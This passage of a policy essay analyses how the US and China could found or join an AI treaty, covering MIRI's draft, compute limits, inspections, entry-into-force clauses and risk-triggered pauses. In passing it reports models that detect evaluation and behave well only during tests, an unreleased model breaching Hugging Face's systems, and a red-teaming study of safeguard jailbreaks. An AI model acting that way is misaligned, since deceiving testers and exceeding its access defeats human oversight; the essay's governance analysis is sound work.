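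Those in Hong Kong who opposed a general slowdown were still willing to consider some limits. Gao said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted the law to require developers to report accidents, and urged the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report to each other. On the American side, Amodei has proposed a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Gao's and Amodei's proposals differ, but both target AI that changes or replaces itself with little human involvement. A treaty that restricted only this kind of research would require each country to give up less than a general halt would, but it could still cover the research that each considers most likely to decide the race.

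The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could matter more than it seems to. At present, each government can dismiss the other's warnings as a tactic. If American and Chinese testers used the same methods and both found that a model escaped its controls, the two governments would have similar evidence about the risk, and each would know that the other had it. Unlike a hotline or a promise, that could raise both sides' estimates of *r* at about the same time.

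## Which treaty terms could bring the United States and China in at the same time?

Even if both governments feared AI, neither would want to be the only one bound by a treaty. Drafters could make the United States and China the founders, binding both from the start. They could write a treaty for many states that takes effect only after both have ratified it. Or they could let other states start the treaty and arrange for the two to join on the same day. These terms differ in which country must move first, what the other can check before it follows, and what happens if one of them leaves.

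### Two rivals as founders

The United States and China would found the agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. It would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore start the agreement and then bring in everyone else.

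The United States and China would form an Executive Council to set policy and the budget. The council would act only when both governments agreed. It would appoint a director-general to run a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Either government could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

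The agreement would limit training as follows.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running those models but could do little to improve them. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous.

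These limits would weaken over time because, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors training.

The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary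 computers could escape notice.

Large groups of chips are easier to find. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared computations to check what the chips were doing. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

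### Who moves first between the founders?

Two governments can become bound at the same time by exchanging their ratification documents at a single meeting, as the United States and Russia did with New START in Munich in February 2011. Domestic approval still came in sequence, with Russia's parliament finishing only after the US Senate had voted. China could also wait for the Senate, and its quicker procedure would keep the gap between the two approvals short.

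Once the agreement is in force, both countries would have to stop large training runs immediately, but they would have up to 120 days to declare their chips. On the efficiency assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for the small cluster, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours. In 120 days it could perform about 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. Either country could therefore finish training a very large forbidden model before it had to declare its chips.

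Scher and colleagues mention a faster option, which seems essential. Members would declare and secure centres with more than 100,000 chips within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty days. Satellites can already find the biggest centres from their buildings and power lines, so each country could check those first. Each country would be much less sure about smaller sites and smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that China has between 100,000 and 1 million smuggled H100s.

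A serious weakness of the proposed procedure for inspecting suspicious sites is that the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. A member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request, but the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus. Each country would also verify the other's compliance itself, using its intelligence services and everything the technical body learned, so it would notice if the other refused an inspection. But it would then have to decide whether to resume the AI race without knowing what the other was hiding. Drafters could deny the inspected country a vote on its own inspection, although that would probably make both governments less willing to sign.

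A country leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines under the other members' supervision. A small country might comply, but nobody could make the United States or China do so. Scher and colleagues suggest some stronger options, including installing switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or putting important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either would make leaving less attractive. But a government would have to trust its rival, or a third country, with the computers that run its banks' and hospitals' AI, and a hacker might find the switch.

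### From hotlines to limits

MIRI does not expect the two governments to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they present as one possible path:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
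3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. They build it once they have solved those problems.

The early stages would let each side learn how the other behaves before it gave up anything important. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would be a small part of the second stage. But each stage takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes verification harder. Their proposed limits mainly restrict training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Once a model could do that, inspectors would also have to monitor how existing models were used, which is more intrusive. Negotiators would need to check whether the models available when they met had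 reached that point.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can work together once they see a common threat as serious enough. Its examples include Britain and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These cases show that rivals can cooperate despite deep mistrust. But the Soviet Union joined Britain only after Germany had invaded Soviet territory, and allies could see one another fighting the enemy. Under an AI treaty, the American government would have to stop its own laboratories before a disaster and trust inspectors to establish that China had done the same. The article acknowledges that people may object that the threat from AI is neither clear nor external.

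### States outside the agreement

The United States and China would have far more power over holdouts than middle powers would have over those two countries. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. MIRI also proposes banning imports of outsiders' AI services. It expects that if the two countries and their close allies all joined, no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

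Outsiders could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors could see how the chips were used. Members would have to stop their people and companies from assisting prohibited research abroad. Under MIRI's proposal, a researcher who moved to a non-member to continue such work would risk arrest.

MIRI's proposal would also reward countries for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and help paying the costs. Joining later would cost less, because monitoring is most expensive at first, when many countries are still outside, and the founders would pay for much of it.

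Article I would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This goes further than treaty law allows, because it would bind states that have not joined. Parties could refuse to sell chips to those states, impose sanctions on them or, as a last resort, rely on the disputed self-defence clause described earlier. Taiwan would need special treatment because of its status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors, much as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party.

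### Two governments deciding for everyone

Other countries that joined would still have little control over the rules. A French company training a model with 10²³ FLOP would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, unless it had an exemption. ASML could not sell a machine to a Japanese factory without the consent of the American and Chinese governments. The United States and China could also amend the agreement for every member, while the other members could only make recommendations. A government might reasonably object that it was handing control of its AI industry to the two countries that had created most of the danger.

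Scher and colleagues keep the deciding group small so that it can respond quickly to changes in the technology. They also say that power over the agreement should reflect who leads in AI, and that the Council could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. Speed is a good reason to leave technical limits to a few governments, but a weaker reason to let them rewrite everyone's basic duties, especially since the director-general could already change urgent limits for thirty days.

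*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same compute limits but gives other countries much more say. Its fifteen-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by all the parties. A majority could approve an inspection or change a compute limit, so neither the United States nor China could veto those decisions. Every party would have to accept any amendment to the main text.

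That would answer the objection about voice and let the council inspect an unwilling power. But the United States and China would have only two of the fifteen votes, and either might refuse to join a body that could inspect its data centres against its will. A compromise would keep their vetoes over compute limits and give other members a vote on inspections and amendments. The two powers would have less control than under MIRI's draft, but they might accept the compromise if they needed the cooperation of states that supply the chip industry.

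### Requiring both to ratify

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), the earliest of the three drafts, also proposes a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹, but it does not consider which states join first. The table compares how the drafts would take effect and how much notice a state would have to give before leaving.

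| Draft | Condition for entry into force | Notice to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | No clause | 12 months |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | No clause | 12 months |
| Miotti | 60 days after any two states ratify | 6 months |

Any two states, such as Malta and Fiji, could bring Miotti's treaty into force. The United States and China could then join, but whichever joined first would be bound thirty days later, even if the other never joined.

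The two drafts without an entry-into-force clause set deadlines that run from entry into force but don't say when that is. By default, all the negotiating states would have to consent first. This would work well for the MIRI agreement if only the United States and China negotiated it. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is meant for governments around the world, so any one of the negotiating states could hold it up. The MIRI agreement also lacks an accession clause, which would let other countries join later without fresh consent from the existing members.

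A treaty for many states could instead enter into force only after both the United States and China have ratified it. The first to ratify could then continue its AI research while it waited for the other. In the earlier example with a 30 per cent chance of disaster, a country would lose nothing by ratifying alone. It would get −1, the same as if both raced, instead of the −3 for stopping alone.

The clause would help even at a 10 per cent risk, because both countries would prefer a joint stop to a joint race and neither would be bound unless the other was too. But once the treaty was in force, either country could still gain by cheating, so they would also need inspections. A country in the lead that expected to gain more from racing than from a joint stop would not ratify.

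Before ratifying, the second country would know that the first had ratified but not whether the first would comply, because the first would not yet have any limits to obey. The two countries could reduce that uncertainty by testing inspections at a few data centres before either ratified.

Each country could also block the whole treaty by refusing to ratify it, and whichever ratified last could demand concessions, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty would depend on far fewer specific states than the nuclear test ban, which requires forty-four named states to ratify, but the United States and China are among the hardest to persuade.

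The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, shows one way to limit such a veto. Under its original terms, it would take full effect only after every state in the region had joined and outside powers had accepted related duties. But any state that ratified could waive those conditions for itself. Mexico and others waived them, and the treaty was in force among them by 1969. Brazil ratified in 1968 without waiving the conditions, so it was not bound. Its rival Argentina had signed but not ratified.

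Argentina joined fully in January 1994 and Brazil in May. By then elected governments had replaced their military rulers, their presidents had visited each other's uranium enrichment plants, and the two countries had set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. The waiver had let the rest of the region start without them, but the new governments and the inspections probably brought them in. They also joined fully only 26 years after Brazil ratified the treaty, and neither had nuclear weapons to give up.

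An AI treaty could use a similar rule. Other countries could choose to be bound early, while American and Chinese duties would begin only when both had ratified. Under this reciprocal entry clause, each power could block the other's membership but not anyone else's. The drawback is that if one power was willing to stop first, the clause would delay its duties until the other joined.

If the United States or China later withdrew, the other would normally stay bound. Each would probably insist that its duties end on the same day as the other's. That would protect it from falling behind while still bound, but one government's withdrawal could then restart the AI race.

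### Joining the Paris Agreement on the same day

The United States and China have already joined one major treaty together, the Paris Agreement on climate change. At a ceremony in China on 3 September 2016, their presidents gave the UN Secretary-General the documents to join it. The agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. The parties that had joined before that day accounted for only about 1 per cent. *The spirit of Paris* (Climate Analytics, 2016) puts the two countries' share at 37.98 per cent.

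| Date in 2016 | Parties | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 3 September | 24 | 1.1% |
| 3 September | 26 | 39.1% |
| Late September | About 60 | 47.5% |
| 5 October | 74 | 58.8% |

The September figures come from IISD (2016) and NEI Magazine, and the October figures come from Harvey (2016), *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*. The Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November. According to ExchangeMonitor, people had at first expected it to take effect in 2017 at the earliest.

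Most of the effect came from the United States and China's combined 38 per cent share of emissions. Without them, states accounting for 55 of the remaining 62 percentage points, or 89 per cent of the other countries' emissions, would have had to join. Once both had joined, states accounting for only 17 points, or about 27 per cent of those emissions, were still needed.

It is harder to tell how many countries joined because the United States and China had joined. The UN said their decision gave others "considerable impetus", but Climate Analytics had already counted another 32 countries that intended to join that year. Governments also had a reason to join before the American election on 8 November, because Donald Trump had promised to pull out. Once the agreement was in force, a party could not give notice of withdrawal for three years and then had to wait another year to leave.

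The United States and China joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 after smaller steps that each could watch the other take. They had announced climate targets together in November 2014, and by the April 2016 signing ceremony both had promised to join that year. On the day they joined, each could verify only that the other had handed over its documents, but little was at risk because countries chose their own emissions targets and faced no penalty for missing them. EESI explains that President Obama could also join without a vote in Congress because existing laws gave him the powers he needed.

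That made the American commitment easy to reverse. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the notice rules delayed its exit until 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and because the three-year period had already passed, the United States left only a year later, in January 2026. China and nearly every other party stayed. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the official record, lists 194 parties.

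Middle powers could bring an AI treaty into force, and the United States and China could agree privately to join later by depositing their documents on the same day. The middle powers would take on the early burden, and neither the United States nor China would have to join first and trust the other to follow. But the middle powers would need to leave terms open for negotiation, since the United States and China are unlikely to accept limits and inspections they had no part in writing.

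Joining on the same day would not stop either country from leaving later, and a departure would matter more than the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement did. China can cut emissions after the United States leaves without falling behind, and it gains cleaner air and a market for its solar panels. It would be much less willing to keep its best AI laboratories idle while American ones resumed work. A long notice period would help only if inspectors could keep working until the withdrawal took effect, since a country that had decided to leave could otherwise start training in secret.

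## Could the duties wait until a danger is found?

If the United States and China joined on the same day, neither would have to go first, but both would still have to halt valuable work immediately over a danger that one of them may not believe in. With a risk trigger, states join early and accept inspections, but they have to pause work only if testers find that an AI system has become too dangerous.

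### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory first described its treaty in TIME in late 2024. The treaty built on "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government promises in advance what it will do if tests reveal a particular dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended such commitments that year. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a list of provisions.

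The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed mostly agree that the first step is to use training compute to pick out models for closer inspection, because compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with ability. They differ on what should happen next. Several would let only one international laboratory train the largest models, starting at 10²³ FLOP in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty and at 10²⁴ in a plan by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Bilge would also ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would make no exception for an international laboratory.

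The most important dispute about a risk trigger is whether danger or safety has to be proved, and by whom. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will act only on proof of danger. He wants tests that would persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, as other high-risk industries must, though they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

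The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work in three steps:

1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it as methods improve.
2. The institutes test every model above the threshold while the developer is still building it, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states make sure that its developer pauses work on it. The risk could be loss of control, another malfunction or deliberate misuse.

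Ideally, the rules would cover military models as well as civilian ones. Even before any trigger was met, cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and inspectors would visit data centres.

The 2025 provisions pause only the model that failed, a narrower pause than the one in TIME. Under the TIME version, members would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control, while systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling, could continue. Pausing only the failed model could hurt the leading country most, because its models would probably reach the danger level first. Chinese developers could carry on until one of their own models failed, and by then the American lead might be gone. A general halt would preserve that lead, which would suit the United States better than China.

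Both versions require the United States and China as members. TIME predicts that once the most powerful countries have signed, they will want to check each other and stop anyone else from building uncontrollable AI. Middle powers could start such a treaty with little burden, since few models on their territory would cross the threshold. But their institutes would depend on American and Chinese developers for access, and a finding against an American model would not oblige the United States to do anything until it joined.

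### Two states that disagree about the danger

Suppose one state thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the trigger will fire, and another thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Each state would lose 100 from a pause, and each loses 8 from inspections whether or not there is a pause. If the danger is real, a joint pause saves each state from losing 400. Assume for now that the tests are always right and that everyone complies.

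| Chance of a trigger | Cost of halting now | Expected cost with a trigger | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 108 | 13 | 20 |
| 50 per cent | 108 | 58 | 200 |

The doubtful state would refuse to halt now, because it would give up 108 to avoid an expected loss of 20. It would sign a treaty with a trigger, which leaves it 7 ahead. The worried state would accept either treaty, but it gains 142 from the trigger and only 92 from halting now. The trigger also gets it a promise from the doubtful state before the danger appears, while the doubtful state still expects to give up little by making it.

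Inspections limit this advantage. A state that puts the danger at 1 per cent would expect to gain 3 from the pause (0.01 × 300) and lose 8 from inspections, so it would stay out. On these numbers, only states that see at least a 2.7 per cent chance of danger would sign. A government that thinks the danger is science fiction would therefore need some other reason to join.

Testing mistakes matter too. If the tests raised a false alarm in one out of every ten cases without danger, the doubtful state would lose another 9.5 on average and refuse to sign. The worried state cares more about missed dangers, and would prefer an immediate halt unless the tests caught more than two-thirds of real dangers in time.

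### Who makes the finding?

TIME gives the decision to the safety institutes because they are public and independent of the AI companies, but they are less independent of governments. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. China had no official institute in early 2025, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

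The most revealing tests require security clearances and deep access, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that the institutes would have to accept one another's results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models. A government that wanted to avoid a pause could delay a test or pressure the people running it.

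Several institutes could judge each model together, but the treaty's provisions do not settle how they would resolve disagreements. Suppose three institutes test independently, and each catches 70 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases. The last two columns show what each state in the example would gain or lose by signing.

| Institutes needed to start a pause | Dangers caught | False alarms | Doubtful state | Worried state |
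|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 27% | −19 | 124 |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% | 1 | 108 |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | −3 | 43 |

Only a majority vote gets the doubtful state to sign. It would also prevent any one government from using its own institute to block a finding. But real institutes would share methods and might make the same mistakes, so a majority vote would probably do less well than this. The country with the model could also refuse foreign testers the access they needed.

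Even two American companies found mutual testing difficult. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Letting a rival government's experts examine an unreleased model would be a much larger step.

Governments can move quickly when they make the finding themselves. According to Fortune (2026), the June 2026 US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even the company's foreign employees. But the government did not publish the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description, which mentioned only unspecified "national security authorities". A finding made this way could stop a company at home, but it would give China no evidence to justify stopping its own companies.

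### Tests that miss the danger or come too late

A test can rule out a danger more easily than it can confirm one. Righetti points out that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably little help to someone making a weapon, but one that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Results can also change with the wording of a question. The UK institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

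Anthropic ran into this problem with its own rules. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company applied the stricter safeguards even though it could not tell whether they had crossed it. It also found that its uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action. That is discouraging for a treaty, because the evidence would have to convince a rival government as well as a cautious company.

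OpenAI was in the same position for 25 days in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

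The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not make clear whether work would have had to stop during those 25 days. Its provisions say that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that members must order a pause once the institutes determine that it does. Neither condition was met between 7 August and 1 September. The first wording would stop work until the developer had reassured the testers, while the second would let it continue until the testers had proved the danger. Drafters would have to choose between them, and the doubtful state would want the second.

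Developers may also be unable to prove safety to the standard that the Existential Risk Observatory has in mind. In TIME, it gave the example of a risk of losing control below 0.002 per cent a year, or one in 50,000, which it compared with the limit for nuclear reactors. The American target that Scholefield and colleagues cite, for damage to a reactor's core, allows five times that risk, or one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI model. From operating experience alone, a developer would need about 150,000 years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the Observatory's standard (3 ÷ 0.00002). Running thousands of copies at once would shorten the wait, but they might all share the same hidden flaw.

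Testing is also getting harder. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, warns that models can increasingly detect when people are studying them, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. A model that behaves well only during tests could mislead all three institutes at once, which would defeat the purpose of having more than one.

Even an accurate test may come too late to prevent harm. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A check just before release would not have prevented this. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 has the same weakness, because the 30-day government review it allows takes place before release, as Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) explains. Tests during development,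 which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires, would be much better if they were frequent enough.

The case for a fixed limit rests largely on this problem. Scher and colleagues argue that states have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. TIME itself concedes that a breakthrough could bring human-level AI within a few months of training. One answer is to set the trigger well below the level the drafters fear. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate they would grow by half between tests three months apart, so the trigger would have to be set at no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level. But a lower trigger would also be set off more often when there was no danger, which would make the doubtful state less willing to sign.

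### Would a leading state stop?

A state can easily promise to stop later, but it would have to keep that promise when it is most tempted to break it. Finding a danger would help, because it would raise each country's estimate of the risk. In the race model used earlier, a country that puts the risk of disaster at 50 per cent should stop if it is more than 40 per cent sure that its rival will too. But an AI system dangerous enough to trigger the duties might also bring a country close to winning the race. If stopping then meant losing 4 points instead of 2, the country would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would stop.

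OpenAI's conduct gives some support to both sides. It slowed down because it suspected a danger, to its own disadvantage, while competitors carried on. But its rules did not require it to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI added safeguards and went ahead, limiting access to the strongest cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It had also begun rewriting the framework as its models approached the levels it describes. A state could not rewrite a treaty alone, but it could insist that its new safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

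The American government would also need legal power to stop a private company. Congress could require a halt whenever the testers found a danger, so that the decision did not rest with a president who opposes binding rules. The public might accept this, since four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. But the president could veto the law, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026.

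Some researchers would build the means to stop dangerous AI projects before anyone agrees on when to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to shut down such projects worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a critical amount of compute. Inspectors can measure compute without judging what a model might do. Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a verified pause.

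Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reach a similar view, although they are more sceptical about slowing AI and unsure whether it would do more good than harm. They want the US government to define in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks, and then to give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They think this would be impossible without preparation now. Their proposed response is milder than a pause, so a company or state would have less reason to evade it.

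If chip registers and inspections were already in place, each government could see its rival's large data centres stop within days of a finding of danger. It would then need to trust the rival less, and would lose less if the rival cheated. But the registers and inspections would have to start years before any trigger, which makes joining more burdensome for the very states that the trigger was meant to attract.

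### What would end the pause?

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty contains no separate rule for lifting a pause. Presumably a developer would have to change the model and satisfy the institutes. Limits on a whole industry are harder to lift. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states could do it, starting from a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have already accepted a cap on training compute, while a few weaker developers remain outside. States would raise the cap in steps when they met agreed conditions.

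Earlier treaties offer little guidance, because none that Finke surveys specifies what would count as success and end the restrictions. They set a time limit, let members leave, or both. The nearest parallel may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against each other's missiles, including defences they had not yet built. It had no end date, but a party could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

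Finke rates seven possible arrangements on four criteria: whether the condition tracks the real risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when states have met it (verifiability), whether each state keeps some freedom to change its mind (sovereignty), and whether similar terms have worked before (precedent).

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
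| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that states agree later | – | – | High | Medium |

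Finke's ranking gives the most weight to accuracy and favours progress in safety. But nobody knows how to define enough progress. One option is to require that a system withstand determined attempts to misuse it. In one experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break a protected system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days. States that had relaxed their limits after the first result would have acted too soon.

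A count of incidents is easier to check, but a good record under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A single global project would end the race between companies, but it might become more powerful than the states that created it.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre so far. Finke includes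 this exit mainly in case a country outside the agreement catches up, and would drop it if no such country existed. But the American withdrawal in 2002 suggests that a powerful member would interpret "extraordinary" as it liked.

If extending the agreement requires everyone's consent, the five-year limit also gives an advantage to any member that wants to resume the race, because that member only has to refuse. Developers who expected this could stockpile chips. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, there would be about 390 times as much after five years (3.3⁵), all available for training on the day the cap disappeared. Raising the cap in steps would avoid that jump, but only if the members had agreed on the steps beforehand. If the limits instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift them, any member could prolong them, even just to hold back a rival. Finke suggests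 that a chosen subset of members could decide, which would reduce the problem but would require everyone to agree on the subset first.

These terms also affect who would join at the start. In the example with two states, suppose the pause lasted longer and each state lost 300 from it instead of 100. The worried state would still gain 42 on balance by signing, but the doubtful one would lose 3. A time limit on the pause could make the doubtful state willing to sign again, but the pause might then end before anyone had made the system safe.

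## Could any existing group of states become the founding group?

Guerreschi's organisation could not recruit even seven states. Governments have formed their own AI groups, and a treaty might start from one of those. The table describes four of them as of late 2026.

| Grouping | Members | Legal force | Duties on frontier AI | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 20 states and the European Union have signed | Binding after five ratifications; it has one | General duties, with an exemption for most research | US has signed; China would need an invitation |
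| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 states and the European Commission | None | None | Open to both; neither has signed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states | Treaty; China ratified first | None announced | China leads it; US is outside |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories in August | Political declarations | None | US leads it; China is outside |

### A convention four ratifications short

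The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its AI convention in May 2024. States outside Europe can also join (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

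The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified, at a meeting in Moldova on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Union is not a member of the Council, so it counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs but not towards the three that must come from Council members. None of the Union's 27 states has signed separately, because its consent binds them under EU law. The three will probably have to come from other European signatories, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the four remaining ratifications came in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

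A low ratification threshold evidently doesn't guarantee that a treaty will enter into force quickly. The AI convention had one ratification more than two years after opening for signature, whereas the mine ban treaty had forty within a year.

The convention would also do little about frontier AI. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them but leaves other businesses more freedom, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. Each party chooses how to deal with those businesses. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main duties to them, the European Union relies on its own AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

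The exemptions are a bigger problem. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the treaties proposed for frontier AI would regulate development at that stage.

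Because this is a framework convention, its parties could add a protocol on frontier AI, but the protocol would have to cover work the negotiators chose to leave out. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, describes the text as a mixture of binding commitments and trade-offs made to reach consensus. A protocol would reopen some of those trade-offs.

The United States could ratify whenever its president and Senate wanted to. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could accede only by invitation after the convention had entered into force, and an invitation requires the consent of every party. Any party, including Ukraine or Japan if they had ratified, could keep China out.

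### The Finnish and Norwegian call

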